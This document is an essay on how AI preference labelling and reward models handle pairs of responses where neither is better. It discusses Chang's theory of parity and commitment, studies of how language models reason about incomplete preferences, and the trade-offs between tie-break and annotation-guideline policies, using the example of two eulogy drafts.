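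The simulated raters in these experiments followed the models' own formulas or noisy versions of them. The results show that training can recover such a rater, but they give no evidence that people label pairs this way. Bianconi knew of no public preference dataset that includes incomparable pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti collected almost the same four answers in an experiment with gambles, so similar data would be a natural first test of the models, although "I don't know" can mean that a person lacks facts as well as that the options have conflicting merits.

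### Can an optimiser notice a hard choice?

A four-label reward model is a partial answer to Wang's argument that optimisers can't identify hard choices. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's planning software adds up each route's scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights engineers tuned in test scenarios, and takes the route with the best total. He argues that listing the undominated routes first wouldn't help, because no later step in such systems distinguishes a hard choice from a tie or an easy choice.

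A reward model that can output "incomparable" can represent an unranked pair, but this information may be lost when a lab uses the model to train an assistant, because the training algorithm needs something to maximise. If the lab combines the model's scores using fixed weights, the resulting total ranks or ties every pair. The lab could instead train several assistants, each for a different weighting, but it would still have to decide which one a user gets.

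An ordinary model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a pair is unranked. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and for a choice between A and B it is highest when each gets half. Wang's point about equal probabilities implies that high entropy doesn't reveal a hard choice. A choice can also be hard when entropy is low, since a judge that always favours the warmer draft would choose it with near certainty even if the pair were unranked.

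As a remedy, he explores an ensemble of reward models that weigh the objectives differently and must agree before the system treats one option as better. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on feeling, three such models would agree that A+ is better than A but disagree about how A compares with B. If the two drafts were exactly tied, all three models would instead give them equal scores.

Wang presents this as a conceptual exploration, not as a tested method. Learned scores are never exact, so two reward models may disagree because their training data or random starting points differed, even if they give each merit the same weight. A lab could check for this by training several copies with the same weights on the merits. If the copies also disagree about a pair, the disagreement is no evidence of a trade-off. The lab would also have to choose weights that the criterion permits, since an ensemble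 with unreasonable members would leave easy pairs unranked.

Even if an agent could identify hard choices, Wang thinks it would have trouble resolving them. People can sometimes form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new, but an AI agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same. He also doubts that asking a person is practical in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, can't always wait for an answer. An AI judge labelling eulogies isn't under that time pressure, so it could pass the pair to a person or leave it unlabelled.

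### Language models given incomplete preferences

Wang grants that his argument doesn't apply directly to large language models, because they can say that a choice is hard. But an AI judge also needs to say so about the right pairs.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B lists of preferences and asked questions about them. Some questions could be answered from the lists. For the rest, the only correct reply was that the question couldn't be settled. All four models did much worse on these unanswerable questions, and in several settings almost never recognised them. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and largest when a model had to work out that a comparison didn't follow from the lists.

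In one task, models had to choose which of two bundles a person would prefer, given only her ranking of the individual items. Suppose one bundle contains her first and fourth choices and the other her second and third. The ranking doesn't settle which she would prefer, because neither bundle is at least as good as the other item by item. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom said that they were assuming she would prefer it. Counting an answer as correct whenever the model stated its assumption barely changed the gap.

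A judge that did the same with eulogies might pick the draft with the single most impressive merit and label it more useful overall. Its labels would be consistent, but readers couldn't tell from them that the judge had added a weighting that wasn't in the guideline.

In another task, the lists ranked only some pairs of items, and the models had to check whether a chain of stated preferences linked two items that weren't ranked directly. When no chain existed, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro tended not to say so. They rejected the list as badly specified or used rough substitutes, such as counting how many items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called items incomparable when a chain did link them, so they scored well on questions where no chain existed and poorly on the others. A judge that often answers "neither is better" may therefore have stopped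 searching too early, so a lab should also test it on pairs with a clear answer.

Explicitly allowing models to say that the answer was unknown had mixed effects. Adding "if known" to the question helped on some tasks, and a multiple-choice format that included "not enough information" helped more. On the chain task, however, that option made Gemini-2.5-Pro better at recognizing questions with no settled answer, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet chose it even when the answer followed from the list.

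Newer models from the same developers may do better. The tasks also differ from judging responses, because Hosseini and colleagues wrote out the preferences and a computer could check what followed from them. A judge comparing two eulogies must first identify their merits and decide how to weigh them, and there is no answer key. So even a perfect score on such tasks wouldn't show that a model can recognise an unranked pair of responses.

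### Several orderings inside one model

Language models may also contradict themselves because they don't have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and each model saw every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings.

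They first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. Suppose a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time. With one ranking and ordinary noise, the rate at which it picks X over Z should be at least the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule far more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The earlier rater who draws fresh weights also breaks the rule, since A+ always beats A and A ties with B, yet A+ beats B only 75 per cent of the time.

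Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. For each choice, the model draws one of several rankings at random, and within that ranking

P(X chosen over Y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × (Bradley-Terry chance)

Here α is the chance that the model picks at random. They report that this mixture predicted unseen choices better than a single Bradley-Terry ranking.

On the moral dilemmas, the fit gave Gemma 4 31B effectively one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five, though the method became less reliable at five in tests on artificial data. It found effectively one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. If a single ranking can't explain the inconsistencies in those cases either, something else must be causing them. Chawla and colleagues mention comparisons on several dimensions and noise that is correlated between items as other possible causes.

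A judge can have several rankings without recognising that a pair is unranked. Suppose it ranks eulogies by warmth in half its answers and by orderliness in the other half. Each time it compares A and B, it uses one of these rankings and confidently names a winner. The two rankings disagree about the pair, but no single answer shows this. The random-choice term doesn't identify unranked pairs either, because within a ranking it applies equally to all pairs, including those with an obvious winner.

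A lab could ask the judge the same question many times and treat a split as a warning, but a split doesn't always mean that the pair is unranked. The fit also produced several rankings on factual questions, with nearly five for OLMo 3 7B on city populations. One of two cities normally has more people, so a split there shows ignorance or inconsistency. Before treating a split over eulogies as evidence that neither is better, the lab would have to check that each ranking reflects a weighting of feeling and order that the guideline permits.

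## How should annotation guidelines treat a pair with no better response?

Even if a lab has good evidence that drafts A and B are unranked on overall usefulness, the author of its guideline still has to decide what raters should do with such a pair. The table shows five possible policies.

| Policy | What happens to drafts A and B | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tie-break | The rater chooses B, under a rule that favours the better organised draft | The lab's rule favours B |
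| Narrower criterion | The rater chooses B as the easier one to read aloud | B is better in that respect |
| Keeping both | The rater marks both as acceptable and neither as better | Both meet the standard, and the rater could not rank them |
| Deliberate choice | The rater passes the pair to a named editor, who chooses A and records why | The editor has decided to favour A |
| Leaving the pair out | The rater skips it | There is no label |

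Only under the narrower criterion is it true that the chosen draft is better, and then only at being easy to read aloud.

### Does a tie-break find the better draft?

A rule meant to break ties sometimes corrects the criterion instead. For example, if a guideline for comparing eulogies doesn't account for the few minutes mourners have to speak, a rule to prefer the draft that fits the time adds a consideration that affects usefulness. The shorter draft may then really be better.

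The rule "when in doubt, prefer the better organised draft" adds nothing of this kind, because organisation already counted when the rater compared A with B. Chang makes a similar point in *Hard Choices* about choosing between a pear and a banana. Joseph Raz holds that even if the two are incomparable, your wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if your wanting it matters to the choice, it already counted in the original comparison, and Raz counts it twice. If it didn't matter before, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one.

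Finding a previously uncounted merit in one response may not settle which is better. Suppose the criterion permits any weight on feeling from 40 to 60 per cent, and B's shorter words make it slightly easier to deliver, which adds 0.25 to its total at every weight. A still leads by 6.4 to 5.85 when feeling gets 60 per cent, so the pair remains unranked. Chang accepts that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one need not be the better career.

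The lab could have adopted the opposite rule and told raters to prefer the warmer draft. If one of these rules favours better eulogies, the drafts it favours should do better on some independent test, such as how many users are glad they read the draft they got. Without such a test, the lab has no evidence that the drafts its rule favours are better, only that the rule labels them so.

### Agreement that a rule creates

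Labs often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels, and a tie-break can produce a great deal of it. Suppose that raters with no tie-break choose A half the time, so two raters who label the pair independently agree half the time. The lab then adds the rule in favour of order, and each rater applies it correctly 95 per cent of the time. Two raters now agree when both follow the rule or both slip:

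0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

The rule raises agreement from 50 to about 90 per cent, and the effect remains after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If the lab shuffles which draft appears on the left, chance agreement over many such pairs is 50 per cent, so kappa rises from 0 to (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81.

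Under the opposite rule, raters would have agreed just as often, but in favour of A. The two drafts can't each be better than the other, so the agreement doesn't show that either is better. A reward model trained only on the labels can't correct for this. A 95 to 5 split gives a Bradley-Terry gap of about 2.9 in B's favour, as if B were far more useful.

Some tie-breaks also make the labels inconsistent. Suppose the rule is "when neither is better, prefer the shorter draft". Draft A has 600 words, B has 605, and A+, the repaired version of A, has 610.

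- A beats B, because neither is better and A is shorter.
- B beats A+, because neither is better and B is shorter.
- A+ beats A, because it is better.

The raters followed a sensible-looking rule without error and still produced a cycle, which no single score per response can reproduce. A lab can avoid this by using the same admissible weighting to break ties for every pair. For example, putting 40 per cent of the weight on feeling ranks B first, then A+, then A.

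A tie-break rule would make the labels consistent, but they would be indistinguishable from labels on pairs where one response was better. The lab can have raters tick a box whenever they use the rule. It could then drop those labels from training, or reverse them if it changed the rule.

### One broad question or several narrow ones

Raters can give a true label when they judge by a narrower criterion, such as which draft is more moving. A lab that collects labels on several such criteria can see where the drafts' merits conflict, but someone still has to decide how much each merit should count when the lab trains the assistant.

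A proposal that circulated online in 2024 would avoid this step by asking raters which response is better with respect to a single covering consideration, such as benefiting humanity. If a user asks how to build a bomb, for instance, raters can see that a refusal is better on that criterion without measuring help and harm in a common unit. The proposal starts from the claim that helpfulness and harmfulness are incommensurable values, so a response's score of 3 for one can't be measured against its score of 2 for the other. A lab that trains a separate reward model for each value and then combines the scores has to fix a trade-off between them, which may work badly in situations the lab didn't foresee.

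The proposal is right that raters can compare responses without a common unit for the values involved. But it doesn't help with the eulogies, because the raters were already comparing them on a single broad criterion. "Benefiting humanity" is even broader, and it gives raters no more guidance on how to weigh warmth against order.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the opposite approach, in which a lab learns a separate model for each value and varies their weights by context. A lab could then give feeling more weight in eulogies than in instruction manuals. They think a single score is reasonable in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade one value for another, such as quality for cost when buying groceries, or correctness for brevity in maths homework. A eulogy fits this description less well, because the daughter may be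 unwilling to say how much clarity she would give up for a moving story, and the lab would be choosing the weights for her.

### Keeping both responses, or neither

*Hard Choices* has an example about marking essays that suits the policy of keeping both. A teacher may give a B to an original but poorly developed essay, and another B to a well-written one that only repeats material from class. Chang says the two are equally good *as B papers* because they fall in the same band. It doesn't follow that they are equally good as papers, and they may instead be on a par.

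A label that keeps both eulogies works like the shared grade. Both meet the standard, and the lab could use both as examples of good answers. But a grade is coarse, and A+ would probably get the same grade as A although it is better. Raters should therefore still compare responses and keep both only when they can't rank them. The lab must also not record the label as a tie, because a tie would misrepresent how A+ compares with B.

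The wording of the label matters too. Wang worries that if only a small group of experts could use an "incommensurable" label reliably, the results would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy. Raters need no expertise to use a plainer label, such as "both would do, and I can't say that either is better". But this label will also cover some pairs in which one response is better and the rater can't tell.

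Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, consider a similar policy for robots, which could treat both options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. This would avoid the false precision of calling one option slightly better, but the robot would first have to recognise that the choice was hard. They think parity makes this especially difficult because it is not transitive. They also don't think parity results from features of the individual items the way "taller than" results from two people's heights, so a robot's training data would have to record it as a feature of pairs.

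Raters would have to label pairs, but a model need not store a separate fact about each pair. If parity arises from conflicting weightings, as it does on the jury analysis, the model can use each draft's separate scores to infer which pairs are unranked.

Leaving the pair out avoids a false label, but the reward model will still rank A and B from their other comparisons. Suppose raters prefer A to a third draft in 90 per cent of labels and prefer B to it in 80 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model treats these as odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so it predicts that raters would prefer A to B at odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent of the time. Training will therefore favour A even though no rater has preferred it to B.

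Skipping these pairs also removes more data from some kinds of request than from others. If raters skip many pairs of eulogies and few pairs of recipes, the lab will learn less about requests like eulogies, where the merits of two responses conflict more often. It should at least record how many pairs raters skip and what the users had asked for.

### Can someone make one draft the right choice?

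A tie-break applies a rule without anyone thinking about the particular drafts. Under the fourth policy, a named person or body considers them and takes responsibility for the choice. Chang's theory of commitment explains how such a choice might be more than an arbitrary pick.

She distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside our will, such as how well a legal career pays, while will-based reasons come from our own commitments. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for choosing one by committing to a feature of it. Someone deciding between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of law and so have most reason to become a lawyer. Another person in the same position might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher.

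Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. She is also free not to commit and may instead "drift" into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, which Chang regards as rational too. The given reasons limit what a commitment can do, so nobody can create a reason to maim people by committing to it.

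On this view, the daughter could commit to the warmth of draft A as her way of honouring her father. She would then have most reason to read A, although it was not the more useful draft before she committed. So even after an ideal choice of this kind, "A is better" would not accurately describe how the drafts originally compared.

Chang starts her argument for this power by claiming that committing is willing something to be a reason, and that this can't be reduced to believing, wanting or intending something. She thinks this activity presupposes that it can succeed, as stipulating a word's meaning does, and that no principle independent of the will could plausibly explain its success. But an activity can presuppose that it can succeed and still fail, as casting a spell does. A sceptic could say that the daughter has simply come to care more about warmth, and that this new preference explains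 her choice without any power to create reasons.

### Can a rater commit on the user's behalf?

Even if Chang is right about the daughter, a hired rater is in a different position, because commitments create reasons only for the person who makes them. If the rater commits to warmth, she may gain a reason to favour moving eulogies, but the daughter, who has made no such commitment, does not.

The rater might instead predict what the daughter would commit to. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which summarises a talk by Chang, reports her view that machines can make such predictions, but that their values will diverge from ours unless the human commits. The same should apply to a human rater. A good prediction is a sensible basis for choosing which draft to send, but the daughter might decide otherwise.

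People can authorise others to decide for them. If the daughter hires a celebrant to run the funeral and tells him to choose the eulogy, his choice settles which one he will read. The rater has no such authority, because she works for the lab and has never met the daughter.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a robot can't supply the missing commitment either. It has no will and no personal autonomy for others to respect, so its choices don't create reasons the way human promises and contracts do. By the same argument, an AI judge doesn't create a reason to prefer response A by labelling it better.

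They also doubt that designers can commit in advance by programming a robot always to choose option P over option R. The robot would no longer recognise the choice as hard, and it might still face a new hard choice between P and an improved version, R+. Designers may also lack the standing to decide. For example, only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's collective decision beforehand. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine exercises power over an election without the authority to decide it.

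That comparison seems too harsh for a lab that chooses a default style. A newspaper editor can decide that obituaries will be warm without usurping anyone's authority, because it is her paper. A lab can similarly decide that its assistant will write moving eulogies unless the user asks for something else. The lab's staff then have a reason to apply the policy consistently, but the policy doesn't give the daughter a reason to prefer draft A.

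The lab should therefore record the editor's choice as a policy, with her name and reasons, and keep it separate from raters' judgements about which responses are better. She should also write down how much weight she gives to warmth, because a decision that covers only A and B would leave raters with the same difficulty when they compare A with B+. The main drawbacks are the time this takes her and the influence of one person's taste on every eulogy the assistant writes.

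### Hard limits and parity in AI design

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory to argue that AI can't resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad aspects of an outcome to one number and so can't represent options on a par. Goodman concludes that people have to commit to an option instead.

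Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men who apply are qualified. An algorithm that recommends exactly the qualified applicants is fair if fairness means that qualified men and women have the same chance of a recommendation, but unfair if it means that male and female applicants overall have the same chance. He cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions for fairness can't in general all hold at once. He thinks some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so a person has to commit to one before anyone can build it into an algorithm.

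But the proof shows only that the conditions conflict. One of them might still be the better standard for a particular job, just as one of two conflicting merits can matter more in a particular eulogy. The argument about numbers also applies only to systems that reduce everything to one number, so it doesn't cover reward models that have several scores and a label for unranked pairs. Goodman's further claim that only people can settle hard choices depends on Chang's account of commitment.

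In Cherwell's February 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, Chang objects that current AI systems are designed as if one option must be better or the two equally good, so they force an answer in hard choices. She wants developers to build models that recognise such choices and present them to us, which she expects to be expensive but considers necessary for alignment. She argues that we would obviously change the structure of models that had no way to represent equality, and that we should do the same for parity. A preference-labelling interface with no tie option comes close to the case she imagines.

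The interviewer objected that such systems would go wrong only in hard choices. Chang replied with the example of parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who accepts them all lives her parents' version of her life. A single eulogy matters much less, and the daughter can ask for a warmer draft. The worry is more serious for training, because if the reward model learns a preference for order from arbitrary labels, it will affect every user's first draft, and most users will never see the alternative.

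Wang criticises Goodman and Chang for not explaining why AI systems need to recognise hard choices, given that we have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without this ability. He also objects that neither discusses advanced language models. His first criticism can be answered, at least for preference labelling. If a lab makes annotators choose between A and B when neither is better, it records a false judgement and then trains on it. To avoid this, the lab needs a label for such pairs and a training method that doesn't turn the label back into a ranking, but it doesn't need a new kind of AI.

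### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what the labels are about. They argue that developers should align an assistant with the norms of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on, rather than with anyone's preferences. They think labelling already works partly this way. A rater who judges how well a response follows instructions is reporting how good it is as assistance, not what she would like for herself.

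Their ideal assistant recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is better. Suppose the daughter shows the assistant both drafts and asks which she should read. In one response, the assistant says that B is better. In the other, it explains that A will probably move people more and that B will be easier to follow. The norm favours the second response, so raters can rank the two responses even though the drafts themselves are unranked.

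Wang replies that norms for a role can also leave options unranked. In the same example, two responses might both explain the choice fairly, one with more sympathy and the other with more clarity. A norm that calls for both qualities may not settle which response is better. Wider agreement would not necessarily help either. Wang imagines experts who agree completely about which values matter, and also agree that no single set of weights is correct. Some pairs would still be unranked for these experts.

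This doesn't make role norms a bad target, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that preferences can be incomplete. Raters can decide some pairs using norms about what an assistant is for, but a guideline based on those norms still needs a policy for the rest.

### The assistant still has to send something

A rater can skip a pair, but the assistant still has to respond to the daughter who is waiting for a eulogy. It could first ask whether she wants something moving or something well structured, so that she can choose, or it could send both drafts. Either approach takes up her time in a difficult week, and whether a question is more useful than a finished draft may itself be a hard comparison.

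If the assistant sends one draft without asking, it can follow the lab's default or choose at random. Wang notes that randomising is fast, uses few resources and may be fairer. Over many users, it would also stop one style from crowding out the other. But it cuts the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which would weaken any claim to hold the agent accountable. Wang doubts that AI agents can be accountable anyway, and the lab would remain responsible for its decision to randomise. A fixed default is more predictable, and the lab can publish it so users know what to ask for if they want something else.

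Neither method requires anyone to claim that the chosen draft is better. The lab can label A and B as a pair that raters couldn't rank and write a separate rule for which one to send. The labels will still be true if the lab later changes the rule.
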